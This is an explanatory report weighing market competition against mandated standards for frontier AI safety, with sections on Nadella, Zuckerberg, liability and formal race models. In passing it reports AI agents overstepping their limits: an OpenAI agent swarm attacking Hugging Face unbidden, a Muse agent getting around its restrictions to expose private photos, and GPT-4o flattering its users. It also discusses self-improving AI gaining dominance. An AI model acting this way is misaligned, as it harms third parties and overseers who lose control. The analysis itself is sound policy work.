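# Market competition or mandated standards: two ways of making AI development safe

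## The question and what is needed to follow it

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time, and a frontier developer is a company that builds one. A handful of these companies compete for customers, staff and investors. Almost everyone involved agrees that the models should be acceptably safe, but they disagree about how to make them so. Some people trust competition between the developers, backed by the courts and government demands. Others want one minimum level of safety that binds every developer, and some of them would put a single authority, or a single project, in charge.

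### The developers at the end of 2026

Legislators need a more precise definition of a frontier model than "most capable", and American ones have mostly based theirs on the amount of computation used in training. California's law, reproduced in the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), including later fine-tuning. The heavier duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the preceding year. The Center for Data Innovation points out that too broad a definition subjects fairly harmless models to needless regulation, while too narrow a definition may let dangerous ones escape. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, shows how narrow a definition can be, reporting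 that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI listed only three models above 10²⁶ operations, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. Anyone who follows the industry would also count Google and Anthropic as frontier developers, so in most discussion "frontier" keeps its looser meaning.

In that looser sense five American companies clearly belong: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Their heads and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia signed a voluntary accord on AI safety with President Trump in September 2026, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). The lead among the five keeps changing. 金融界's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon came first in the blind user votes on the Arena website for the week of 9 to 15 November. The best-placed Chinese model for building web pages, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro,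 came twelfth in the report's table. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 then overtook the Google model on a separate scorecard, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. The technology blogger Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI*, calls the frontier a two-horse race between Anthropic and OpenAI, with annualised revenue of about $81 billion and $70 billion respectively. That may be a fair description of revenue, but it is hard to square with Google's first place on Arena.

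Competition among AI developers is strong, whatever its effect on safety. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta released 12 models between 7 October and 18 November, and 44 in the year up to 18 November, according to Amar Ujala's Hindi newspaper report *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026).

### Which harms are in dispute

The simplest harm is to the customer, as when an AI agent wipes a company's records or a chatbot gives its user dangerous medical advice. An ordinary market gives AI companies some incentive to prevent this kind of harm, because the person who suffers is often the person who pays, and can complain, leave or sue.

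Harm to third parties is different from harm to customers. A criminal may use a model to take down the computer network of a hospital that never bought it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), names cyberattacks and bioterrorism as the main misuses he fears. He also fears serious economic disruption and the loss of control of AI systems.

Loss of control means that a model acts against the wishes of both its developer and its user, and that they cannot reliably stop it. In July 2026, during a security test, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had given them that target. The incident was both a loss of control and a harm to a third party, so the categories overlap. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm that behaves no better could take over the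 entire internet with a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He gives no calculation for this.

Legislators have concentrated on extreme harms. California's law calls a risk "catastrophic" if one incident could kill or badly injure over 50 people, or cause property losses above $1 billion. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) lists the ways a model might cause such harm: giving expert help with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user. A model that ruined ten small firms would fall far below the threshold. CSIS notes that European rules also cover large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights.

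No catastrophe large enough to meet California's definition has happened yet. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's briefing, notes that none of the incidents the leading developers have recently disclosed caused more than $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. Both sides therefore argue from small incidents and forecasts, and the lack of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence about future models.

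### Six terms from ordinary industry

Economists call a harm an externality when it falls on someone who is neither the seller nor the buyer and the price does not reflect it. A tannery that dumps its waste into a river can sell leather for less, while the pollution harms fishermen downstream. Much third-party harm from AI works the same way. A bank that buys a model, for example, has little reason to pay extra for safeguards that would protect a hospital rather than the bank itself.

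Externalities contribute to a race to the bottom, in which competition makes firms cut safety. If one haulage company lets its drivers skip their rest breaks, it can undercut the others, which lose contracts until they do the same. Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) similarly warns that without uniform and enforceable standards, some AI companies will cut corners for profit and leave society to bear the consequences.

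In a race to the top, the same pressure makes firms copy each other's safety measures. Once one hotel chain advertises smoke alarms in every room, its competitors look careless without them. Anthropic's founders built the company on this idea, and Amodei (2026) explains how it works in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. New recruits tell the companies they turned down which safety practice drew them to Anthropic, and those companies then take more interest in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect. Amodei is a chief executive describing his own firm, and he gives no figures. He grants that the race to the bottom is "very real", that the method works best for the company in front, and that being in front speeds up the whole field. The blogger thezvi objects to this last point in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He argues that drawing rivals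 into both races at once isn't worthwhile if the best safety practice in the industry is still badly inadequate.

Liability is the duty to pay for harm one has caused. For example, a surgeon who ignores accepted practice may owe the patient damages. Liability can turn an externality back into a cost for the firm if the victim can prove who caused the harm and the firm can afford to pay. Neither condition is certain to hold when a criminal has used a model or when the harm is an epidemic.

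A standard is a stated requirement, like the reliability rules that American electricity companies follow to prevent blackouts. Companies can agree on a standard among themselves. It is a mandated standard if the law requires it and an authority can enforce it. A licence is permission that must be obtained in advance. For example, a surgeon may not operate until the state has licensed her, however skilled she is.

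### From open competition to a single project

Proposals for making AI safe can be ranked by how much they leave to individual companies. The proposals that leave the most to companies rely on competition, together with liability and government demands. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta have argued for versions of this approach. Government demands are forms of state pressure short of a general rule, such as purchase conditions, threats, or orders about particular products. For example, CSIS records that on 12 June 2026 the US government barred people who are not US citizens from two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, while no other developer had to change anything.

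A little further along the range from competition to mandates, the industry sets a minimum standard that every frontier developer must meet. The September accord with Trump is a step in that direction. According to Brookings, any purely voluntary code is only as good as its weakest member, and nobody can enforce it.

The law can instead set a common standard. In a letter to the Senate on 16 September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organisations called for "mandatory, binding, and enforceable safety standards" set by the government rather than the companies. Their minimum also includes compulsory independent audits and freedom for states to go beyond the federal rules.

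An authority that can block a model goes further still, and its powers could vary widely. Anthropic's draft federal bill, as Baker Botts describes it, would let only the Department of Commerce act, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. The department would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk on the Californian scale, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape. A licensing agency would reverse the burden by requiring the company to satisfy it before going ahead. On 30 November Amodei suggested that the government might have power over training as well as release, according to *AI leaders beg* (2026), Ya Libnan's reprint of an Axios article.

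At the far end, one national or international project builds the most capable models in place of competing companies. People can want this for reasons other than safety. In late 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) cites the recommendation as a sign of the growing desire to outpace China.

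A ban does not fit neatly on the scale. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s* reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar propose to permanently outlaw superintelligence, meaning AI beyond human ability. Their ban would leave open how companies should build AI short of that level.

Few people hold only one of these positions. Amodei wants companies to compete on safety, but he also wants a law that binds them and some coordination with China. Brookings combines an enforceable minimum with market rewards for firms that exceed it. The dispute is over which element to rely on when they conflict, for instance when a developer finds a fault just before a release and a rival is ready to take its customers. Relying on competition works only if the fear of lawsuits and a damaged reputation is strong enough to make the developer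 delay the release. Under a mandated standard, the developer has to wait and can expect its rival to be under the same rule.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, thinks such rules would burden the wrong firms. He called Amodei's November proposals regulatory capture, in which regulated firms shape the rules to their own advantage. Large developers can absorb the fixed costs, he wrote, while makers of small custom models cannot. The framework behind Anthropic's draft bill partly addresses this objection. It would cover only developers that train very large models and have either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion. But exempting small firms also exempts their models. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier Californian bill in 2024, he warned that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous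 as the large ones it covered.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) distrusts Amodei from the opposite direction. He agrees that an unrestrained commercial race is the worst arrangement, notes that Anthropic is currently winning it, and doubts that the industry should police itself at all.

### From the 2023 summit to December 2026

In 2023, the year after ChatGPT appeared, OpenAI openly favoured licences for powerful models, President Biden issued an executive order on AI risks, and governments met in Britain for the first AI Safety Summit. Leading AI companies signed voluntary commitments in Seoul the following May. The political mood changed in 2025. At the Paris summit that February, Vice President JD Vance complained of "hand-wringing about safety", and Britain and the United States then removed the word "safety" from the names of their AI testing institutes, as Kraus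 recounts. The Trump administration set out to remove rules it considered burdensome, and in December it created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, although California and New York enacted laws on frontier models that same year. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos after reports that the model could find thousands of software flaws on its own. The White House briefly considered a government review before release, CSIS writes, but made it voluntary in June. After the Hugging Face attack, the developers themselves began to ask for binding rules. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes OpenAI's request in early September. Amodei called for binding rules a few days later, and OpenAI and Anthropic both did so again on 30 November. In early December, the Associated Press reported that several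 bills were circulating in Congress, but members had not agreed on their core provisions or on whether a federal law should override state laws.

### Four questions for every case

Two arrangements with similar names can work quite differently, and the differences come out under four questions:

- Who sets the bar?
- Who checks whether a company meets it?
- What happens to a company that fails?
- Which harms does the arrangement miss?

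The companies and the White House agreed on the terms of the September accord, and internal and external auditors are largely responsible for checking compliance. Because the accord is voluntary, a company that breaks its promise under it does not break the law. The accord does not cover harms from the models of developers that did not sign, such as Moonshot.

California's law requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework, which is its own set of rules for managing catastrophic risk. The law does not prescribe how strict the framework must be, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explains. The company decides that itself, and the state can then hold it to the rules it wrote.

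## The case for competition: Nadella and Zuckerberg

Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta both describe forces that would restrain AI developers even without a common bar, a minimum level of safety that every frontier developer must meet. Nadella gave his reasons in an interview mostly about business, and Zuckerberg gave his to argue against a coordinated slowdown. Both men sell AI, so they have a commercial interest in the answer, as Amodei does.

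### Nadella: several suppliers, and a human who answers in court

In the February 2025 interview *Satya Nadella*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked the head of Microsoft which companies would profit from AI. Nadella expected several winners. He recalled that when Microsoft started selling cloud computing, investors told him Amazon had already won. He disagreed, because years of competing with Oracle and IBM had taught him that corporate customers want more than one supplier. He expected them to want more than one supplier of AI models too. He made a partial exception for consumer products, where one company can sometimes take the whole market, and pointed to ChatGPT's early lead.

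Nadella's other reason was open-source software, which anyone may copy and change. Windows was closed, and open-source alternatives developed alongside it. He thinks open AI models will likewise stop the owner of a closed model from taking the whole market. These are usually open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter.

These predictions are about market structure, and Nadella did not present them as a theory of safety. All six suppliers in a market could still sell unsafe products. Nadella also said that if AI turns out to be as powerful as people claim, the state will not "sit around and wait" for private companies, but he didn't say what it would do.

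When Patel asked about superhuman intelligence, Nadella replied that the law is based on humans owning property, having rights and being liable, and that nobody can deploy a powerful AI system today unless a human takes legal responsibility for it. He thinks developers will run into trouble in the courts before runaway AI becomes a practical problem: "No society is going to allow for some human to say, 'AI did that.'" Patel objected that some country might have a more lenient legal system. Nadella answered that the world already knows how to deal with rogue states.

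Nadella also wanted Microsoft to accept its own liability, and therefore to deploy AI where the company could control what the system was able to do, such as in a closed software environment. Patel pointed out that AI systems were already searching the web.

Nadella's safeguard applies when someone deploys a system, but the attack on Hugging Face came from one of OpenAI's own tests. A court may still make OpenAI pay for the damage, but a rule that somebody must take responsibility for a product before customers use it does little about an accident in the developer's own laboratory.

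### Zuckerberg: alignment sells, and power should stay spread out

Zuckerberg posted his argument on X on 15 September 2026, three days after Amodei had asked the industry to slow down. He wrote that every developer already has "the responsibility and incentive" to train its models safely and can act on its own, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes his commercial reason, which is that people will not want agents that are "misaligned with them". Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks such as sending emails or booking flights, and alignment here means that the system does what its user wants. Zuckerberg wrote that any developer that neglects alignment "will fall behind", and Chris Thomas of Reuters reports that he also expected "significant"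 liability for developers whose models cause harm.

Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that people and businesses will move to models that are aligned with them if Meta's are not, according to Business Today's *Meta’s Mark Zuckerberg says AI labs don’t need to slow down*.

Mathur (2026), in *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*, reports that Zuckerberg called independent evaluators "industry best practice" and asked for a larger and more varied group of them. But he would leave it to each company to hire its own.

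Zuckerberg had made his case at greater length on 10 August, in *The Future is for Everyone*. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he argues, that person could win cases he deserved to lose, but if everyone had one, the courts would be fairer than they are now. He applies the same reasoning to computer security. If only one person had superhuman hacking skill, that person could break into almost anything, but if everyone had it, they could all repair their systems. He therefore considers concentrated power the greatest danger, whether a company, a government or an AI system holds it. He particularly fears developers that train powerful models and keep them for themselves, because nobody else would have a system that could check them.

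He does want Meta's board to approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release meets them. He also wants developers to give the government early versions of their models during training, so that it can repair critical computer systems before the public gets access. He opposes a fixed review period, because America might lose its lead over foreign developers with a delay of even one month.

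Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells chips to most of the competing companies, supports speed more openly. At a conference on the day of Zuckerberg's post, he said that companies should pause if their product is unsafe and otherwise "run as fast as they can", Quiroz-Gutierrez reports. He called the choice between speed and safety a false one. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) adds that he regards safety as a matter for engineers rather than lawmakers, and trusts market pressure to hold companies to account. Speed and safety often go together in engineering, but a company that follows Huang's advice and pauses has no assurance that a rival with the same fault will pause too.

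### The delay of Muse

Zuckerberg cites Muse, Meta's personal agent, as evidence that companies will stop by themselves. Meta postponed the product in April 2026 to make it more secure. "We didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would," Zuckerberg wrote. Meta launched Muse in the United States on 8 September. Vishal Shah, a vice president at Meta, said that the extra work had allowed Muse to "hit the minimum bar we needed to", according to Arab News' *Meta launches Muse AI agent in US with app integration*. One of the protections is a separate agent that checks Muse's planned actions and sometimes makes it ask the user first.

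The delay is evidence for his view. Meta gave up about five months of sales of a product central to its plans, without an agreement that its rivals would wait too. This counts against the claim that competition always forces a company to release at once.

However, Meta both set the minimum bar and decided that Muse had reached it. A few weeks before the launch, its engineers found flaws in the software that separates each user's copy of Muse from Meta's own systems. At least one flaw could have let an ordinary user reach confidential databases, according to UNN's *Vulnerability was discovered in Meta’s Muse AI agent before launch*, which summarises an investigation by the technology site 404 Media. Security staff worked nights and weekends on repairs. An anonymous Meta employee told 404 Media that they had to finish without moving the launch date, and that the repairs were hasty. 404 Media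 also saw internal messages about the scramble, though the employee may be wrong about the quality of the repairs. In the week of the launch, employees were still reporting serious flaws. In one case, according to The Straits Times' *Meta launches AI agent that can access other apps to send emails*, an agent got around its restrictions and exposed someone's private iCloud photos.

The delay also does not show what Meta would do if a model endangered people who aren't its customers, because Muse's most likely faults, such as leaked messages and unwanted purchases, hurt the people Meta wants to keep as customers. It does not show either that Meta would wait if waiting meant losing. Meta was ahead of its competitors in consumer agents after the launch, according to The Straits Times' *Not a-Muse-d! As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent*, so it had not lost the market by postponing.

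### The argument in five premises

Neither man sets out his case as a list. Combined, their statements give an argument with five premises:

1. Several developers will stay in the market, so customers can leave a careless one.
2. Customers can tell which models are safe.
3. Customers want safety enough to change supplier for it.
4. A developer whose model causes harm will have to pay for it.
5. If a dangerous model appears anyway, rival systems or the state can contain it.

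If all of this is true, a careless developer loses more than it gains, and a common standard adds little. But customers can protect only themselves, so when a model harms someone who never bought it, the case for competition depends on liability and containment. Such cases have already happened. Chan and Ortutay (2026) note in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that the August essay came out days after a Meta model had hacked another company.

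### Premise 1: several developers will stay in the market

The evidence for this premise is good at present. Five American companies and their Chinese rivals are in the market, and Nadella's corporate customers can usually split their work among several models.

Zuckerberg's argument, though, is about personal agents for billions of people. These are consumer products, where Nadella was least sure that competition would last. Meta can advertise Muse to the more than 3.6 billion users of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. A person who has connected an agent to her email, calendar and bank may also find it tiresome to switch to another company's.

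Open-weight models limit the power of a dominant supplier, since no company can take away a model that people have already downloaded. They are less useful as a check on dangerous behaviour, because anyone who downloads such a model can alter it and remove its safeguards.

### Premise 2: customers can tell which models are safe

Muse's early record is a fair test of the case for competition because its faults affected its own users. A Reuters investigation carried by The Straits Times describes an employee whose agent added two bank balances to a message about fishing weather, though he had never given it any bank details. Another employee received a reminder to answer a message on Signal, an encrypted messaging service she hadn't knowingly connected. An employee also reported that Muse had booked a non-refundable stay for someone without permission.

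Meta called such cases isolated incidents and said that many of the apparent mix-ups between accounts were hallucinations. Reuters had the internal posts but could not establish whether the bank balances belonged to other customers or the model had made them up. A person deciding whether to download the app has much less information. Customers are even less able to judge catastrophic risks, because using a model to plan meals does not show them how well it can help to design a pathogen.

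The best reply is that rivals and journalists will do the checking, so customers need not. Signal competes with WhatsApp, and its staff helped Reuters reproduce Muse's access to Signal messages on an Android phone and an Apple laptop. Apple then restricted the tools Muse had used on its laptops, which effectively closed that route. Apple had changed its system after a magazine columnist accused Muse of reading his private chats. Some banks and retailers have blocked agents. Publicity and other companies' self-interest brought about a repair without any new rule, and a public authority might well have taken longer.

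By then, however, people had downloaded Muse more than 10 million times. The method also works only if outsiders can find the fault. Signal's staff could test an app on a phone, but they could not have tested a model that Meta had not released. Zuckerberg's independent evaluators might fill the gap if they have access to unreleased models and publish comparable results. If every developer chooses its own evaluators and what they examine, customers will struggle to compare the results.

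### Premise 3: customers want safety enough to change supplier

People want an agent that does not leak their messages, but it's less clear that they want everything else that counts as safety. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made the model flatter its users and endorse their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

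OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had looked good in automated tests and that users in a small trial had seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update because of the good results from users, a decision it later called wrong. It had also begun to train the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's measures of what customers preferred had therefore favoured the worse product.

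Defenders of competition can fairly answer that the market corrected the mistake. Users complained in public, and OpenAI reversed the update within days, far faster than any legislature could have acted. Such a correction works when users can notice the fault in ordinary conversation and the damage is slow enough for the company to respond in time, but it would not have worked for a fault that did irreversible damage on the first day.

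A further difficulty is that Zuckerberg defines alignment as an agent sharing its user's goals rather than the values of the company that made it. Most people's goals are harmless, and he reasonably complains about a model that would not help with a letter on the grounds that standardised testing is unethical. But a fraudster also prefers an agent that shares his goals. Zuckerberg acknowledges that there must be "important legal and safety boundaries". Customer demand cannot produce all of them, because some exist to stop customers from doing what they want.

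Despite Muse's faults, about a quarter of the people who have set up an account use it each day, according to Meta. Many of them probably hadn't heard of the faults, so this figure doesn't show whether they would trade safety for convenience.

### Premise 4: a developer whose model causes harm will have to pay

Meta's recent history shows that liability can cost a large technology company serious money. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle lawsuits in which American states alleged that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to addict children. Meta did not admit wrongdoing. The lawsuits were not about AI, as Hindustan Times' *Zuckerberg rejects calls to slow AI boom* points out, but they concerned harm spread over many people, which is often hard to bring before a court. Earlier that month, Lee (2026) noted in *Don’t buy Zuckerberg’s ‘good guy of AI’ act* that Meta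 was already paying hundreds of millions of dollars in damages for harming children.

The settlement can also support the opposite conclusion. Meta expected to spend more than $130 billion on AI chips and other infrastructure in 2026, so even the full $18 billion is about 14% of one year's investment. The states were also suing over products that had been on the market for years. taz's *Die Zukunftsvision von Mark Zuckerberg*, a hostile German newspaper column, criticizes Zuckerberg's essay for not mentioning the trial that 29 states had begun days before. The omission matters because Zuckerberg relies on liability as a deterrent. If the states' allegations are true, the prospect of being sued did not deter Meta in time.

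A larger problem arises when the damage exceeds what the company owns. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion has a model with a 1% chance of doing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the developer can lose at most $100 billion, so its own expected loss is only $1 billion. It therefore has a financial reason to take only about a tenth of the precautions it should. The hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that Amodei forecasts from a rogue swarm of agents would exceed what many companies own.

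Insurance could help, because an insurer that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to inspect its customers and charge careless ones more. Munich Re has sold cover for failures of AI systems since 2018. But the Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some business policies. An executive at the broker Aon said that insurers could absorb a $400 million loss at one company, but not a failure that caused ten thousand losses at once. Many businesses may rely on the same model, so one fault can affect them all on the same day.

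Companies also try to pass liability on to their users. Meta's terms of service for Muse make the user responsible for what the agent does. A court may not enforce this term, and it cannot bind people who never agreed to it, but it casts some doubt on the claim that fear of liability keeps Meta careful.

Defenders of liability can reasonably reply that precautions against ordinary accidents also make a large disaster less likely. A company that wants to avoid small claims will confine its agents, record what they do and limit their permissions. The owners of a company worth $100 billion will also take the risk of losing all of it seriously. This argument is fairly convincing for cyberattacks, where small incidents come first and developers can learn from them what to fix. It is weaker for biological weapons, because the first successful claim might follow an epidemic. Lawmakers could make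 developers carry insurance, as they do with drivers, but compulsory insurance would itself be a mandated standard.

### Premise 5: rivals or the state can contain a dangerous model

Zuckerberg cites Hugging Face as a recent example of wide access helping defenders. He says the company relied on widely available open models to repair its weaknesses after the security incident. In computer security, finding vulnerabilities and fixing them often take the same skill, so spreading that skill can strengthen both attackers and defenders.

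Biology is different because giving a million people expert biological assistants does not make them immune to a new pathogen that one of them releases. Zuckerberg recognises this difference, but he points out that criminals have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have seldom done so. He would control physical materials and speed up the approval of treatments instead of restricting knowledge, and he would adjust the strategy if harmful examples emerge. Controlling materials is sensible whatever one thinks of competition, but waiting for a harmful example is a poor plan if the first one could kill thousands of people.

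The newsletter Platformer objects that Zuckerberg treats AI safety as a question of who holds power, when the more pressing question is whether anyone can control the systems at all. This is slightly unfair, since his essay has a section on controlling superintelligence, but that section also contains the most damaging point against his own argument.

It concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves with little human help. Zuckerberg writes that any developer that does not let its AI direct substantial computing power towards this "will inherently fall behind". He imagines a system that learns to get 100 times as much intelligence out of the same electricity. If it ran on 2% of the world's computing power, it would have about twice the effective power of everyone else combined. He wants most computing power to serve people's own goals, and in September he urged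 other developers to make the same commitment. On his own figures, a company could keep that commitment by devoting 98% of the world's computing power to people's goals, and still create the single dominant system he fears with the other 2%.

Zuckerberg answers that several developers might reach self-improvement at about the same time and balance one another. That is possible, but the market doesn't guarantee that they will get there together, and he concedes that there is no clear reason to expect such systems to be benevolent. Rival systems also can't reliably check one another if they share the same faults. Competition was supposed to make developers careful, but here it pushes them towards the research that he considers most dangerous.

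Nadella also says that the state will not stand by. He is probably right, but to stop a dangerous model, officials need to know about it early, understand it and have the legal power to act. Zuckerberg's proposal to hand over early versions would help with the first two, but because it is voluntary, it gives officials no power over a developer that refuses.

### Could a central rule-maker do worse?

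Even where competition fails, a rule-maker might not do better. In *Competition in AI Regulation*, Bronwyn Howell (2024) argues that nobody knows the best rules for a new industry at the start, so different sets of rules should compete as products do. She writes that the worst outcome would be rapid agreement on one global set of standards, because a mistake in it might hold back the whole industry for years. Her example is broadband, where Europe's strict rules led to less and later investment in new fixed lines than the looser rules in the United States.

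On the day of Zuckerberg's post, Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of America's Federal Trade Commission, said that people should be "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that lobby for new rules while seeking exemptions from competition law, Thomas reports. Amodei had asked for such an exemption so that rivals could coordinate a slower pace. Regulatory capture is a real danger, and an agreement among competitors to slow down could protect their profits as well as the public.

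Howell's argument is strongest against detailed rules that dictate how every developer builds a model. It is weaker against a minimum requirement, such as outside testing before release, which still lets developers compete over better methods. Her broadband example also measures investment rather than safety, and a country that chooses poor broadband rules can change them later. Countries can learn from competing safety rules in the same way only if the failures are small enough to recover from. Howell accepts that governments may turn the most successful rules into law as the industry matures, so much of her disagreement with supporters of mandated standards is about timing. She wrote in July 2024, two years before the attack on Hugging Face.

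## A model of the race: when rivalry lowers safety

Zuckerberg expects a developer that neglects safety to lose its customers. Economists and AI researchers have built formal models of the opposite concern, that a careful developer will lose the race. They specify the players, what each can choose and what each earns, and then work out which choices the players will settle on. The result is usually a Nash equilibrium, where no player can do better by changing only its own choice.

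### A small worked example

This model is the report's own illustration, and its percentages are not forecasts. Each of n firms has one unit of effort and spends x of it on speed and 1 − x on safety. A firm's chance of winning the race is its share of the firms' total speed, so a firm twice as fast as its only rival wins two times out of three. The winner earns 1 if its system is safe, which has probability 1 − x, and 0 otherwise. The losers earn 0.

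If X is the total speed of all the firms, a firm that chooses x expects to earn x(1 − x)/X. A little more speed improves its chance of winning but makes the prize less likely to pay out. The firm does best where these two effects balance, which calculus puts at (1 − 2x)X = x(1 − x). Since the firms are identical, they all choose the same x in equilibrium, so X = nx. Substituting gives n(1 − 2x) = 1 − x, and therefore:

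x = (n − 1)/(2n − 1)

With two firms, x is one third and the winning system is safe with probability 67%. That probability falls to 60% with three firms and 56% with five. It stays above 50% however many firms join, because even a firm under heavy competitive pressure earns nothing from an unsafe system.

Each of the two firms expects to earn 0.33, and both would earn more if both slowed down. Suppose they promise each other to spend 90% of their effort on safety. Each then expects to earn 0.45. But if one firm keeps the promise, the other does best by raising its speed from 0.10 to 0.23, which raises its expected earnings to 0.54 and cuts the honest firm's to 0.27. Both firms can foresee this, so neither has much reason to trust the promise. If the law requires 90% safety and an authority can enforce it, neither firm can cheat, and both prefer the rule to open competition out of self-interest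 alone. A legal minimum below 67% would change nothing, because both firms already exceed it.

Liability works differently. Suppose a winner whose system is unsafe must pay damages L, measured in multiples of the prize. Its expected earnings become x(1 − x − Lx)/X, and the same steps give:

x = (n − 1)/((2n − 1)(1 + L))

With two firms, damages equal to the prize raise safety to 83%, and damages of four times the prize raise it to 93%. Damages of about 2.3 times the prize would raise safety as much as the 90% rule.

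However, a firm can't pay more than it owns, and a firm with an unsafe system gets no prize, so it can pay damages only from its other assets. Suppose an unsafe system does harm worth ten times the prize. If the firm had to pay for all the harm, safety would reach 97%. But if its other assets are worth only as much as the prize, it goes bankrupt at L = 1, and safety stays at 83% even if the court awards more.

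Buyers can also change the result. Suppose customers care about both speed and safety, so each firm's chance of winning depends on its speed multiplied by its safety. Safety then rises to 75%. If customers cared only about safety, the result would be a pure race to the top, with both firms putting all their effort into safety.

The prize may also be split more evenly than in the model. If the firms share half of the market equally regardless of which comes first, and each earns its share only if its own system is safe, safety rises to 80%.

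| Two firms | Probability that the system is safe | Expected earnings of each firm |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 67% | 0.33 |
| Legal minimum of 90% safety | 90% | 0.45 |
| Damages equal to the prize | 83% | 0.33 |
| Damages of four times the prize | 93% | 0.33 |
| Buyers value safety as well as speed | 75% | 0.38 |
| Half the market split equally | 80% | 0.40 |

Liability makes the systems safer but leaves the firms no richer, because the damages they expect to pay cancel what they gain from fewer failures. A legal minimum standard does make them richer, so selfish developers in this position would rather have one than tougher courts. This may partly explain why some of them ask for a standard.

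The row on buyers assumes that customers can see how safe a system is. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models this more realistically. In its model, firms that ignore precautions move faster and take a larger share of the market, but with some probability the public finds out, nobody adopts their products and they earn nothing. Whether ignoring precautions is profitable then depends heavily on the chance of exposure, which was the weak point in Muse's case.

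### Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman: rivals who know too much

The best-known model of an AI race comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In it, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's system then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

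A team values its own success at 1, another team's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0. Armstrong and his colleagues call e "enmity". At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, while at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The number µ measures how much skill counts compared with risk-taking. When µ is large, a team gains little by skimping on safety.

Suppose first that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and each extra win is worth se to it. But it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases it now runs an additional risk ε of disaster. The gain and the loss balance at s = µ/(en), or at full safety if that exceeds 1. With µ = 1 and e = 1, the probability of disaster is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. If the two teams' enmity is halved to e = 0.5,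 they choose full safety and the probability of disaster falls to zero.

The risk of disaster is higher when every team can see every other team's capability. In the example with two teams, it rises from 50% to 67%. The leading team only has to discourage the second, so it chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by e, and a narrow lead means very little safety. Today's developers are closer to this case than to ignorance, because they can read one another's scores on public leaderboards every week. The result concerns knowledge of capabilities, so it doesn't justify hiding safety practices.

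More teams usually mean more danger in this model, but they can lower the risk when skill matters far more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams gamble, and a weak team is unlikely to win against a large field. With e = 0.5 and µ = 5, the formulas give a risk of 3% for two teams and about 1% for five.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge, share discoveries and agree on common aims. The result depends on the assumptions that one team wins and that only the winner can cause a disaster. The attack on Hugging Face does not fit these assumptions well, since OpenAI's agents did their damage during a test, before OpenAI had won the race.

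### Why a firm might enter a race it expects to lose

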